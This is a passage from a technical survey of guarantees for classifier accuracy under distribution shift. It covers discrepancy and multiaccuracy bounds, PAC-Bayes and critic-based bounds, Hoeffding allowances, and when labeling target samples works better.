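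The learner must accept when the training and test inputs have the same distribution, but it may refuse whenever the distributions differ, even if the only difference is a harmless change in brightness. A refusal therefore does not show that accuracy is low.

### Multiaccuracy

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, starts from a sharper version of the classical bound, in which the discrepancy concerns only the classifier $h$ in use:

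$$\mathrm{disc}_h = \sup_{f\in H}\big(P_{D^*}[h \ne f] - P_D[h \ne f]\big).$$

This is enough for the classical proof, which moves only the disagreement between $h$ and $h^*$ from the target to the source. In the threshold example, the classifier at 0.5 and the one at 2 disagree on all target inputs and half the source inputs. No other threshold gives a larger difference, so the guaranteed accuracy rises from 0 to 0.5 if $\lambda$ is 0.

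He then replaces both the source error and the discrepancy with a single quantity, the shift multiaccuracy error:

$$\mathrm{SMAE}(h) = \sup_{f\in H}\big(P_{D^*}[h \ne f] - P_D[y \ne f]\big).$$

It is small if, for every $f$ in the class, $h$ disagrees with $f$ on the target at most slightly more often than the source labels do on the source. Computing it takes labeled source data and unlabeled target data. Taking $f = h^*$ gives $P_{D^*}[h \ne h^*] \le \varepsilon_D(h^*) + \mathrm{SMAE}(h)$, and adding the target error of $h^*$ yields

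$$\varepsilon_{D^*}(h) \le \lambda + \mathrm{SMAE}(h).$$

One can minimize the new quantity directly. In the threshold example, let $h$ answer 1 on each target input with probability $u$. Its disagreement with the threshold at 0.5 contributes $u$, and its disagreement with the threshold at 2 contributes $(1-u) - 0.5$. The larger of the two is smallest at $u = 0.25$, where both are 0.25, so the target error is at most $\lambda + 0.25$. This bound is exact if the target labels are all 0, where $\lambda$ is 0 and the true error is 0.25, and also if they are all 1, where $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the true error is 0.75.

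However, if the target labels are all 0, the fixed threshold at 0.5 is always right, and the random classifier is wrong a quarter of the time. The random classifier has the better guarantee because it hedges between labelings that we cannot distinguish using the data.

Stavropoulos also shows that SMAE is at most $\mathrm{disc}_h$ plus the multiaccuracy error, which is the same quantity computed on the source alone. Training can bring the multiaccuracy error close to 0, but usually not the source error. Suppose there is no shift and 10% of labels are flipped at random. The best classifier has an error of 0.1, and the classical bound gives 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A randomized classifier that flips 10% of the best classifier's answers has a multiaccuracy error of 0, which gives a bound of 0.2, but its true error is 0.18. The second classifier has a lower bound even though it is less accurate, and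 $\lambda$ still cannot be observed.

Stavropoulos also uses the SMAE to define testable learning more strictly. Whenever a learner accepts, its SMAE must be at most $\epsilon$, which limits its target error to $\lambda + \epsilon$. The usual earlier definition allowed an error of up to $\lambda + \epsilon$ plus the lowest source error in the class. Existing algorithms still work after a change to their training phase, but he proves that the stricter task is at least as hard as ordinary learning with noisy labels. For linear classifiers with normally distributed source inputs, any algorithm that uses the data only through approximate averages of bounded functions needs time $d^{\Omega(1/\epsilon)}$, while the best known algorithm takes $d^{\tilde O(1/\epsilon^2)}$.

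## How tight are guarantees when they are computed for neural networks?

For a neural network, nobody can compute two of the three terms in the classical guarantee. The joint error λ requires target labels, and the HΔH-divergence requires a search over all pairs of networks that an architecture allows. In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) checked 25 published bounds for such obstacles. They assumed covariate shift and overlap, meaning that every input possible in the target is also possible in the source. Even under these assumptions, 22 of the 25 bounds had a term that requires target labels. By their count, none of the 25 papers had reported the value of its whole bound.

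Two of the three remaining bounds were still unusable because they limit sampling error with complexity measures that are intractable or far too large for neural networks. Breitholtz and Johansson instead limited the sampling error in these two bounds with PAC-Bayes, a method the third already used. For comparison, they added a fourth bound that, unlike the others, needs target labels.

### The penalty for training

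A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a probability distribution over networks, usually the trained weights plus random noise. It includes a penalty for how far this distribution is from a prior chosen independently of the data used to compute the bound. If the prior comes from training on a separate part of the data, it is close to the final weights, and the penalty is small.

The version with importance weights shows how the penalty interacts with the shift. Let $\beta$ be the largest ratio of target density to source density at any input. Let $\hat\varepsilon_w$ be the average error on $m$ source examples, with each example weighted by its own ratio, and let KL be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained distribution and the prior. For any $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 chosen in advance, the average target error of networks drawn from the trained distribution satisfies, with probability at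 least $1-\delta$,

$$\varepsilon_{D^*} \le \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\hat\varepsilon_w + \beta\,\frac{\mathrm{KL} + \ln(1/\delta)}{2\gamma(1-\gamma)\,m}.$$

If both distributions are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$ for every weight, KL is the squared distance between their centers divided by $2\sigma^2$. Take a small network with 60,000 weights, $\sigma = 0.03$, $m = 20{,}000$, $\gamma = 1/2$ and $\delta = 0.05$:

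| Distance of each weight from the prior | KL | Penalty without shift (β = 1) | Penalty with β = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3,333 | 0.33 | 3.67 |
| 0.003 | 300 | 0.03 | 0.33 |

Under distribution shift, the density ratio multiplies the penalty, so a penalty that is tolerable without a shift can make the bound vacuous. Moving the prior closer to the final weights greatly reduces the penalty, because the KL divergence falls with the square of the distance between them.

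Breitholtz and Johansson trained a network for one pass over a random part of the source data and centered the prior on its weights. They then trained the same network for up to five passes over all the source data and computed the bound on the part they had not used for the prior.

The penalty is only necessary because the final network was also trained on the examples used to test it. If a developer keeps $m = 20{,}000$ labeled source examples out of training, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the weighted error of a single fixed network with a margin of $\beta\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2m)}$. For $\beta = 11$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.095, regardless of the network's size.

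### Two tasks with a known density ratio

Both test tasks were built to satisfy the assumptions. In the first, the networks had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9 in images from MNIST and MNIST-M, which has the same handwritten digits on colored photographic backgrounds. The source contained 1/12 of the MNIST-M zeros and 11/12 of the MNIST zeros. The MNIST-M share rose by 1/12 with each digit, up to 10/12 for the nines, and the target contained all the remaining images. An MNIST-M zero was therefore 11 times as common in the target as in the source, the highest ratio for any image.

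The known proportions determine the total variation distance (TV). The share of MNIST-M images differs between source and target by 10/12 for zeros, 8/12 for ones and so on, and the TV is the average over the ten digits, 0.417. For a network with source accuracy 0.95, the simple TV inequality then guarantees a target accuracy of at least 0.533, without density weights or a prior. This guarantee is not vacuous, but it is barely better than guessing between two labels.

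In the second task, the networks had to recognize chest X-rays with no finding. The source was almost all of the CheXpert collection plus 20% of the ChestX-ray14 collection, and the target was the other 80% of ChestX-ray14. The TV is 0.91, so the TV inequality guarantees almost nothing. The largest density ratio is again about 11.

### What the four bounds gave

Two of the bounds start from an identity for problems with two labels. If two networks drawn at random from the trained distribution disagree on an input, exactly one of them is wrong. The average error is therefore $e + d/2$, where $e$ is the probability that both are wrong and $d$ is the probability that they disagree. Unlabeled inputs are enough to measure $d$ on the target, so only $e$ requires source data.

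The multiplicative bound limits the target's $e$ to at most $\beta$ times the source's. If both networks are wrong on 2% of source images, this term is 0.22, even if those images are rarer in the target. Importance weighting avoids this by weighting each mistake by its own ratio. The additive bound adds the change in $d/2$ and the change in $e$ to the source error. Computing the change in $e$ requires target labels. The fourth bound adds the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between source and target images to the source error and the penalty.

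Breitholtz and Johansson computed all four bounds for LeNet-5, a fully connected network and the much larger ResNet-50. With priors that weren't trained on any data, every bound exceeded 1 on both tasks. With priors trained on part of the data, some bounds fell well below 1. The additive bound was the tightest overall, but it needs target labels and can't be computed in practice. The importance weighting bound was almost as tight, and was the tightest of those that don't need target labels. The multiplicative bound was generally looser than both.

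The X-ray task is a weak test of the importance-weighted bound. No CheXpert image occurs in the target, so the correct weight for all of them is 0. The remaining source images, about 22,400, come from ChestX-ray14, as the target does, and all have the same weight. The weighted source error is therefore the error on a labeled sample from the target's own collection. The digit task is a better test because both kinds of image occur in both the source and the target, but Breitholtz and Johansson used the exact weights there. They warn that even a small error in estimated weights could change the bound considerably.

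At the start of training, the MMD was the largest part of the MMD bound. Training cannot reduce it, because it depends only on the images. The bound has no factor $\Lambda$ in front of the MMD, so it assumes that the network's error probability behaves like a function of norm at most 1. With a Gaussian kernel, this excludes any network whose error probability rises from 0 to 1 within one kernel width. Breitholtz and Johansson recommend this bound when overlap fails, but note that no test can confirm its assumption in that case.

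The bounds also didn't help much in deciding when to stop training, since the bound and the target error did not reach their lowest values at the same point. The bounds tended to be lower for architectures that did better on the target, but Breitholtz and Johansson consider that evidence inconclusive.

### Bounding one classifier with a critic

Street-view house numbers and handwritten digits share no images, so the density ratio between them is infinite. Rosenfeld and Garg proposed a guarantee that needs no ratio and applies to a single trained classifier $h$ instead of a distribution over networks. It uses the disagreement discrepancy between $h$ and another classifier $h'$:

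$$\Delta(h,h') = P_{D^*}[h \ne h'] - P_D[h \ne h'].$$

Suppose one function $y^*$ gives the correct label of every input in both source and target. Disagreeing with $y^*$ is the same as making a mistake, so

$$\varepsilon_{D^*}(h) = \varepsilon_D(h) + \Delta(h, y^*).$$

Without target labels, nobody can compute $\Delta(h, y^*)$. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with $h$ on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. The critic stands in for the worst labeling that is still plausible. They assume that its discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels:

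$$\Delta(h, y^*) \le \Delta(h, h').$$

Write $\hat\varepsilon_D$ and $\hat\Delta$ for the values measured on $n_S$ source and $n_T$ target examples that played no part in training. Under the assumption, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\varepsilon_{D^*}(h) \le \hat\varepsilon_D(h) + \hat\Delta(h,h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}}.$$

The last term allows for sampling error and comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Each target example adds either 0 or 1 to the target average, depending on whether the critic disagrees with $h$. Each source example can add anything from −1 to 1 to the source average, because it enters both the error and the disagreement. The source range is twice as wide, and Hoeffding's inequality squares it, which explains the 4.

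At $\delta = 0.01$, the sample-size term is 0.048 with 5,000 source and 5,000 target examples. If the measured source error is 0.10 and the critic's discrepancy is 0.15, the upper bound on target error is the sum of these three numbers, 0.298. With 5,000 source examples but only 68 target examples, the size of the smallest target samples in Rosenfeld and Garg's tests, the sample-size term is 0.19.

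The largest possible $\Delta(h,h')$ over a class is the one-classifier discrepancy that Stavropoulos uses. His version of the classical bound adds λ to this discrepancy, while Rosenfeld and Garg replace λ with their assumption.

### How much the assumption contributes

Since the target error equals the source error plus $\Delta(h, y^*)$, assuming $\Delta(h,y^*) \le \Delta(h,h')$ is the same as assuming that the bound holds, apart from sampling error. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge this, but argue that people can judge the assumption in this form. Because the critic $h'$ is chosen to make the discrepancy large and the true labels are not, a reasonably flexible critic should usually find a larger discrepancy than the true labels give.

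The threshold example from domain adaptation theory shows how such a guarantee can fail. In that example, $h$ makes no mistakes on the source and the best threshold critic has a discrepancy of 0.5, so the guaranteed accuracy is 0.5. But if the target labels are all 1, the true accuracy is 0. The guarantee fails because no threshold fits labels that go from 1 to 0 within the source and back to 1 in the target.

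A more flexible critic would have prevented the failure. But if the critic can be any function and the source and target inputs do not overlap, it can agree with $h$ on the whole source and disagree on the whole target. The discrepancy is then 1 and the bound is always vacuous. The critic must therefore be restricted for the guarantee to be informative, but the restriction can also make the guarantee false. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics, which take as input either the features in the network's second-to-last layer or its logits (the scores it computes for each class). There are far fewer logits than features, so a critic that uses only logits gives smaller discrepancies.

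The critic can also give an upper bound on the overlap without any assumption, because its disagreement with $h$ is a valid test function. If the discrepancy measured on fresh data is 0.4, then, ignoring sampling error, the overlap is at most 0.6, however badly the critic was trained.

Target labels can confirm the assumption afterwards. For shifts with at least 500 target examples, Rosenfeld and Garg checked whether the measured target error was too far below the bound to be explained by chance. At a failure probability of one in a million, this confirmed the assumption for 55.7% of the shifts with features and 25.7% with logits, and left the other cases open.

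### Comparison with confidence-based estimates

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image datasets, with shifts that included digital corruption, satellite photos from later years, tissue slides from other hospitals, and sketches in place of photos. They compared it with methods that estimate accuracy from the classifier's confidence, of which average thresholded confidence (ATC) had the smallest average error. ATC sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples below it equals the classifier's source error, and estimates the target error as the share of target examples below the same threshold. For example, if a classifier errs on 10% of source images, the threshold is set so that 10% of source images fall below it. If 25% of target images fall below that threshold, the estimated target error is 25%.

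The table gives the mean absolute error of the predicted accuracy. It also gives the coverage, which is the share of cases in which the true error did not exceed the predicted error. It separates networks trained adversarially to align source and target features from all others.

| Method | Mean error, not aligned | Coverage, not aligned | Mean error, aligned | Coverage, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
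| Critic on features | 0.281 | 100% | 0.192 | 100% |
| Critic on logits | 0.150 | 98.9% | 0.094 | 75.0% |
| Critic on logits, no sampling term | 0.083 | 75.6% | 0.064 | 41.7% |
| ATC | 0.067 | 30.0% | 0.084 | 18.3% |
| Average confidence | 0.106 | 12.2% | 0.108 | 1.7% |

Coverage means little without the average gap between the guarantee and the true accuracy, since the vacuous bound "error at most 1" has 100% coverage. For the networks without alignment, the critic on logits gave guarantees that were on average 15 percentage points away from the true accuracy and failed in about 1 of 90 cases. Almost half of the 15 points came from the sampling term, which more target images would reduce. ATC's average error was less than half as large, but it overestimated accuracy in 70% of cases, by an average of 8 points.

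The comparison is fairer if the user can subtract a safety margin from the estimates. Rosenfeld and Garg chose a margin so that 95% of the estimates on ten of the datasets were no higher than the true accuracy, then applied it to the eleventh, and repeated this for each dataset. ATC then had the same mean error as the critic on logits, 0.150, but its coverage was 94.4%, about 4 percentage points lower. When ATC still overestimated accuracy, it did so by almost 9 points on average, compared with 0.1 for the critic. With a margin aimed at 99% coverage, ATC's mean error rose to 0.309, and its coverage was still only 97.8%. Choosing a margin also requires labeled data from past shifts, which the critic does not need.

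### Why adversarial alignment breaks the guarantee

Coverage fell to 75% for aligned networks because their training works directly against the critic. Any critic can act as a domain classifier that answers "source" where it agrees with $h$ and "target" where it disagrees. Its balanced accuracy at this is

$$\tfrac12\big(1 - P_D[h\ne h']\big) + \tfrac12 P_{D^*}[h \ne h'] = \frac{1 + \Delta(h,h')}{2}.$$

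Adversarial training changes the features until domain classifiers do badly. If no domain classifier of this kind is more than 55% accurate, no critic's discrepancy exceeds 0.1, and the bound limits the increase in error from source to target to 0.1 plus the sampling term. The actual increase can be larger, depending on the true labels.

The extreme case is the earlier example of cats and dogs, where perfectly matched features limit the target accuracy to 75%. Every critic on those features has a discrepancy of 0, so apart from the sampling term, the bound implies perfect accuracy. Users at least know when to expect this failure, because it depends on how the network was trained.

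### Discounting the overlap

Two papers from 2025 changed how the critic learns, one to make the bound tighter and the other to make it more reliable. In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) observe that where source and target overlap, the training objective pushes the critic to both agree and disagree with $h$ on the same kinds of inputs. They argue that this makes training unstable and the critic more pessimistic than necessary. They therefore train a domain classifier and multiply each target example's disagreement term by the estimated probability that the example comes from the target. Target examples that look like source examples then count less, and the critic mostly agrees with $h$ on them.

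Mishra and Liu tested both methods on nearly the same image datasets as before, plus a set of online comments. For networks trained without adversarial alignment, with critics on logits:

| Method | Mean error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and Garg | 0.153 | 98.9% |
| Mishra and Liu | 0.119 | 93.4% |

The new bound was 3.4 percentage points closer to the true accuracy on average, and when it failed, it overestimated accuracy by only 2.9 points on average. But both methods used $\delta = 0.01$, which should limit failures to at most 1% of cases, and the new method failed in 6.6%. Mishra and Liu suspect that the domain classifier sometimes overestimates the overlap.

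The additional assumption may also be at fault. Under this assumption, $h$ makes no more mistakes under the target distribution than under the source distribution within the region of overlap. This is false for the street images, where the share of night images rises from 20% to 50%. The region of overlap contains everything, because every kind of image occurs in both sets, yet the error rises from 0.12 to 0.225. If the method ignored the whole region, it would guarantee an error of at most 0.12 plus the sampling term. The actual method discounts images gradually. With equal numbers of source and target images, a perfect domain classifier gives a night image a 71% probability of coming from the target, so the image keeps most of its weight.

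### Critics that miss the largest discrepancy

All these methods train the critic with a smooth loss, because $\Delta$ jumps whenever a prediction changes and so cannot be maximized directly. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove that with more than two classes, the losses used until then can lead to the wrong critic, even with unlimited data and no restriction on the critic.

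Disagreeing with $h$ at an input increases the discrepancy if the target density there is higher than the source density. With $K$ classes, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss favors disagreement only if the source density is below $K/(2K-2)$ times the target density. For two classes this factor is 1, which is correct. For ten classes it is 0.56, so the critic agrees with $h$ wherever the source density is between 56% and 100% of the target density, although it should disagree.

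This can make the guarantee false for a mild shift. Suppose the street-image classifier chooses among ten labels and the share of night images rises from 20% to 30%. The source density of night images is then 67% of the target density. A critic that disagrees with the classifier on all night images has the largest discrepancy, 0.1. The old loss instead produces a critic that agrees with the classifier everywhere, whose discrepancy is 0. Apart from the sampling term, the resulting bound on the error is 0.12, but the true error after the shift is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.155.

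Marchant and colleagues propose the loss $-\log(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the critic gives to the label chosen by $h$. Minimizing this loss lowers $p$ without favoring any other label, and they prove that it leads to the largest discrepancy when data are unlimited and any critic is allowed. In a replication, it gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and network. For adversarially aligned networks, the number of false guarantees fell from 13 to 6. At small values of $\delta$, both losses still produced more false guarantees than promised.

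They also attacked the guarantee by altering a share of the target images, changing each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range, so that the true error rose while the bound stayed low. These results are for a network trained on CIFAR-10, and each row comes from a single run:

| Target images | Share attacked | True error | Bound with old loss | Bound with new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photos | 0 | 0.093 | 0.194 | 0.287 |
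| Newly collected photos | 50% | 0.357 | 0.202 | 0.285 |
| Frost added | 0 | 0.169 | 0.265 | 0.567 |
| Frost added | 50% | 0.357 | 0.270 | 0.519 |
| Coarse pixels | 0 | 0.320 | 0.479 | 0.769 |
| Coarse pixels | 50% | 0.489 | 0.439 | 0.653 |

When half of the images were attacked, the old loss gave false guarantees in all three cases, and the new loss did so in one. Without an attack, both losses gave true guarantees, but those from the new loss were much looser. For low-contrast versions of CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, the new bound on the error was 1, which is vacuous, while the true error was 0.33. Some of the tightness of the earlier bounds thus came from critics that had not reached the largest discrepancy.

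### Reweighting and outside models in 2026

*Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) also uses averages of features, here to estimate accuracy on tabular data. It gives the labeled source examples the weights closest to uniform that make the averages of chosen features equal those in the target. The reweighted source error is then the estimate of the target error, and it differs from the true value by at most the discrepancy between the reweighted source and the target, plus λ.

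Whether this works depends on the features. In one of their examples, the reweighted source has half its probability at −1 and half at 1, while the target has half at −2 and half at 2. The means match, but classifiers with thresholds at −1.5 and 1.5 disagree on every source point and on no target point, so the discrepancy is 1 and the bound is vacuous. Amoukou and colleagues prove that the discrepancy is zero if every pattern of disagreement between two classifiers in the class is a weighted sum of the features and a constant. Decision trees would need one feature for every region that a tree can define, which is far too many. They instead use ten bins for each column and for the model's prediction, and report estimates of target error that are 30% to 70% better than those of competing methods. Because the bins only approximate the required features, an unknown part of the discrepancy may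 remain.

The λ in this bound is for the reweighted source, and Stavropoulos warns that reweighting can raise it as far as its maximum. In the earlier example of harmful reweighting, where all target labels are 0, the reweighted source has the same inputs as the target but opposite labels. The discrepancy therefore falls to 0, but λ rises from 0.1 to 1, which makes the bound vacuous.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* argues that confidence-based estimates that use only a classifier's own outputs become less reliable under shift, because the shift also biases those outputs. Its method adds a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, as a second source of evidence. This makes the estimates more stable, but they are still not guarantees, because the foundation model can be wrong about the same images.

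## How is an upper bound computed from real samples, and when are test labels the better choice?

An auditor who wants to compute an upper bound starts with two samples of inputs, one from the source and one from the target. The source inputs should have played no part in training the classifier. A network can respond differently to images it has memorized, so its hidden layers may separate old images from new ones even when nothing has shifted. The auditor sets aside part of each sample for choosing test functions and keeps the rest for evaluation. The procedure then has five steps:

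1. Choose a feature space, such as the raw inputs, a hidden layer or the classifier's output. Any fixed transformation is safe, because processing never increases TV.
2. Fix the test functions in advance (for example, a list of balls), or train a domain classifier on the data set aside for this.
3. Average each test function over the evaluation inputs from each distribution and take the gap.
4. Subtract an allowance for sampling error. The result is $L$, a lower bound on TV at a chosen confidence level, and $U = 1 - L$.
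5. Insert $U$, the source accuracy $p$ and the accuracy $q$ on the shifted part into $q + (1-q)\min(p, U)$.

Fu and colleagues leave out step 4. They replace each average with its sample value and appeal to the law of large numbers, which guarantees the right answer only as the samples grow without limit. Their calculation takes very little computation. With their default of 50 balls, it requires one mean and 50 proportions per sample.

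### The allowance for sampling error

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent bounded variables strays from its expected value. If $X_i$ lies between $a_i$ and $b_i$ and $S$ is the sum, then, as MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives it,

$$P(S - \mathbb{E}[S] \ge t) \le \exp\!\Big(\frac{-2t^2}{\sum_i (b_i - a_i)^2}\Big).$$

With $m$ source and $n$ target inputs, the gap in a test function is a sum of $m$ terms with range $1/m$ and $n$ terms with range $1/n$. The squared ranges add up to $1/m + 1/n$. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$, the accepted probability of failure, gives the allowance

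$$t = \sqrt{\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac1m + \tfrac1n\Big)\ln\tfrac1\delta}.$$

For 1,000 inputs from each distribution and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 0.055.

An auditor who tries many functions and reports the largest gap tends to pick one that chance has inflated. The probability that at least one of $k$ gaps is too large by $t$ is at most the sum of the $k$ separate probabilities, so replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/k$ corrects for the search. If the auditor does not know in advance which average will be larger, each function counts twice. At 95% confidence, the allowance is then:

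| Functions tried | 1,000 inputs from each distribution | 10,000 inputs from each distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.061 | 0.019 |
| 50 | 0.087 | 0.028 |
| 1,000 | 0.103 | 0.033 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.132 | 0.042 |

The number of functions has little effect because the allowance depends only on its logarithm. Trying several feature spaces multiplies this number and needs the same correction. For balls around one center, the related Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers every radius at once, with an allowance of 0.094 for 1,000 training and 1,000 test inputs. It also covers every cutoff on a domain classifier's score.

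Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of a variable, so its allowance for sampling error is needlessly large when a test function is almost always 0. In the 12-dimensional example of Michel and Näf, the higher cutoff gave a gap of 0.0062 on 10,000 inputs from each distribution. Hoeffding's allowance is 0.017, so the gap is too small to show that TV is above zero. Their bound for a fixed cutoff subtracts 1.645 estimated standard errors, which is 0.0015 here. If the auditor had chosen that cutoff beforehand, the lower bound on TV would be 0.0047 (the true value is about 0.0097). But this bound relies on a normal approximation, and Michel and Näf show that such an approximation can fail at any sample size if the classifier marks only a handful of inputs.

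Means need an allowance too. Even when two distributions are identical, their sample means differ, and the distance between them is never negative, so errors in different coordinates do not cancel. For inputs within distance $r_B$ of the origin, a standard argument gives an allowance for Fu and colleagues' mean term of

$$\tfrac12\sqrt{\tfrac1m+\tfrac1n}\,\Big(1 + \sqrt{2\ln\tfrac1\delta}\Big),$$

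whatever the number of coordinates. For 1,000 inputs on each side it is 0.077. When every pixel of an image becomes brighter by 0.1, the mean term after centring is 0.10, so samples of this size prove a TV of only 0.023.

All these allowances assume independent inputs. A thousand frames from ten videos are closer to ten observations than to a thousand.

### Two ways to get a false bound

Suppose a domain classifier gives each input the label of its nearest neighbor in the training data. If the auditor scores it on the same data, every input is its own nearest neighbor and the classifier is always right, even when source and target are identical. The measured TV is 1, or 0.945 after subtracting Hoeffding's allowance. With $q = 0.2$, the auditor would conclude that target accuracy is at most 0.24, although it may still be 0.95. On new data, the domain classifier would be right half the time,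 which would indicate no shift.

Simpler models have the same problem when there are many features. A linear classifier on a layer with 2,048 units can separate almost any 1,000 source points from any 1,000 target points. In *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, Chen and Lei (2026) call training and scoring on the same data "double dipping". Hoeffding's inequality cannot correct for it, because the classifier can fit the same sampling errors that the allowance should cover.

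Splitting the data solves the problem but leaves fewer inputs for training and for scoring. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) suggests leave-one-out instead, where each input is scored by a new classifier trained on all the others. Cai and colleagues describe cross-fitting, which needs less computation because it divides the data into several parts and scores each part with a classifier trained on the rest. Both methods use every input for training and scoring. But the classifiers share most of their training data, so their scores are not independent and the simple allowance no longer applies. Chen and Lei prove that a normal approximation works for large samples if the training procedure is stable enough, though they use this kind of test for a different purpose, to compare real labels with labels drawn from a classifier's own probabilities.

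The other false bound comes from using too small a radius $r_B$. Suppose a sensor reads between −1 and 1, with an average of 0, and a fault makes it report 100 in a random 1% of target cases. The means differ by 1 and the true TV is 0.01. With the correct radius of 100, the mean term is 1/200 = 0.005, which is a valid lower bound on the TV. An auditor who uses the largest reading in the source sample, 1, as the radius gets a mean term of 1/2 and concludes that the overlap is at most 0.5, when it is 0.99.

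Using the largest norm across both samples as the radius would prevent the error here, but the allowance for the means requires a radius that does not depend on the evaluation data. The auditor can instead choose the radius from the data set aside earlier and move any evaluation input outside the ball to its surface.

### A full example

Suppose a domain classifier trained on separate data correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 held-out source inputs and 900 of 1,000 held-out target inputs. The estimated TV is 0.90 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.80. Suppose also that $p = 0.95$ and $q = 0.2$.

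The simplest allowance treats the two samples separately and accepts a 2.5% chance of failure for each. Hoeffding's inequality then allows 0.043 on each side, so both true rates are at least 0.857. TV is at least 0.714 with 95% confidence, and $U$ is 0.286. The upper bound on accuracy is

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.286 = 0.429.$$

A less wasteful allowance improves this somewhat:

| Allowance for sampling error | TV is at least | Accuracy is at most |
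|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, each sample separately | 0.714 | 0.429 |
| Hoeffding, both samples together | 0.745 | 0.404 |
| Exact binomial limits for each sample | 0.759 | 0.393 |
| Normal approximation | 0.778 | 0.378 |
| None | 0.800 | 0.360 |

The source accuracy does not affect these results because $U$ is smaller than $p$. If the target were known to contain a copy of the source, Fu and colleagues' formula would give 0.41 instead of 0.43.

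The value of $q$ affects the bound much more than the choice of allowance does. With $q = 0.5$, the bound in the first row rises to 0.64. If $q$ is unknown, the bound is 1, however large the samples are.

### Labeling 300 inputs instead

The auditor could instead draw 300 target inputs at random, have someone label them, and count the classifier's correct answers. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of $\sqrt{\ln 20/600} = 0.071$, so with 95% confidence, the true accuracy is at most 7.1 points above the measured one. The same margin can give a lower bound instead, but the auditor has to choose the direction in advance. Bounding the accuracy in both directions requires a margin of 7.8 points.

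If the classifier gets 108 of the 300 right, the measured accuracy is 0.36 and the upper bound is 0.43, the same as in the full example. Computing the bound from labels requires no source data, domain classifier, $p$, $q$ or assumption about the shift. This bound also falls when the measured accuracy is lower. At a measured accuracy of 0.20 it is 0.27, while the bound from the distance stays at 0.43. The same 300 labels could also have provided a guarantee, which the distance cannot provide.

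A reviewer who only wants to show that a classifier misses a requirement may need very few labels. Suppose a hospital requires an accuracy of 0.9 and the classifier's true accuracy is 0.35. A classifier with an accuracy of 0.9 would get six or fewer of ten random inputs right only 1.3% of the time, while this one does so 97% of the time. Ten labels are therefore usually enough to reject it at 95% confidence. The upper bound from a distance is worth computing only if the reviewer cannot get even ten labels or has to repeat the test very often.

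### The circularity objection

The bound from the distance is informative only if $q$ is known. The usual way to learn $q$ is to label inputs from the shifted part, and those labels could instead be used to measure the accuracy directly.

Combining a distance with labels from the shifted part can give a looser upper bound than labeling a random sample of target inputs. Suppose the auditor labels 300 inputs from the shifted part, finds that the classifier is right on 20% of them, and splits the permitted 5% failure probability equally between the bounds on $q$, the accuracy on the shifted part, and TV. Then $q$ is at most 0.278, TV is at least 0.739, and accuracy is at most 0.47. If the overlap is 0.2 and the classifier is right on 95% of the shared part, the target accuracy is 0.35, and labels for 300 random target inputs would typically give an upper bound of 0.42. Sampling from the shifted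 part is also difficult because inputs aren't marked as belonging to it.

One reply is that $q$ may come from another source. For a backdoor, a security team can take it from its threat model, which describes what the team expects an attacker to do. A company may also have measured $q$ during an earlier incident of the same kind.

A stronger reply is that one value of $q$ can serve for many tests. Suppose a photo service receives its usual images mixed with images that carry a known trigger, and the share with the trigger changes daily. Accuracy is 0.95 on ordinary images and 0.2 on those with the trigger. A domain classifier marks 10% of ordinary images and 90% of triggered ones. Each day the service runs it on 1,000 new images and compares the share it marks with the share in 1,000 held-out source images. When these shares equal their expected values, the results are:

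| Images with the trigger | Images marked | Upper bound on accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 10% | 18% | 0.931 | 0.875 |
| 40% | 42% | 0.751 | 0.650 |
| 80% | 74% | 0.511 | 0.350 |

These bounds use Fu and colleagues' formula because the stream contains a copy of the source, and they hold with 95% confidence for any one day. Labeling 300 images a day instead would take 9,000 labels a month. If the two marking rates are reliable, the service can also estimate the share of triggered images directly. On the third day the estimate is (0.42 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.40, which gives the true accuracy of 0.65.

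The bound may be false if $q$ changes without anyone noticing, for example because the attacker switches to a weaker trigger that the network often resists. A few labels could check the old value of $q$. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) develops such a check for a related problem, in which class proportions change and someone has already proposed a correction based on a regulation, a bridging experiment or knowledge of the field. The test updates with each new label and needs no fixed sample size. With small batches, confirming the proposed correction worked better than estimating a new one from the same labels. The method does not cover $q$, but a value carried over from an earlier incident is also a proposal that labels can confirm or refute.

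Labels may also arrive too late. A bank that defines default as 60 days without payment cannot label this week's loans for at least two months, but it has the applications immediately. With a bound computed now, the bank can stop a failing model during that wait. This reply still requires a value of $q$, so it works only together with one of the others.

### What a small labeled sample adds

An auditor with 300 labeled and 30,000 unlabeled target inputs can use both. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine a small labeled sample with a model's predictions on a large unlabeled one. The resulting confidence intervals are valid whichever model makes the predictions, and better predictions make them shorter.

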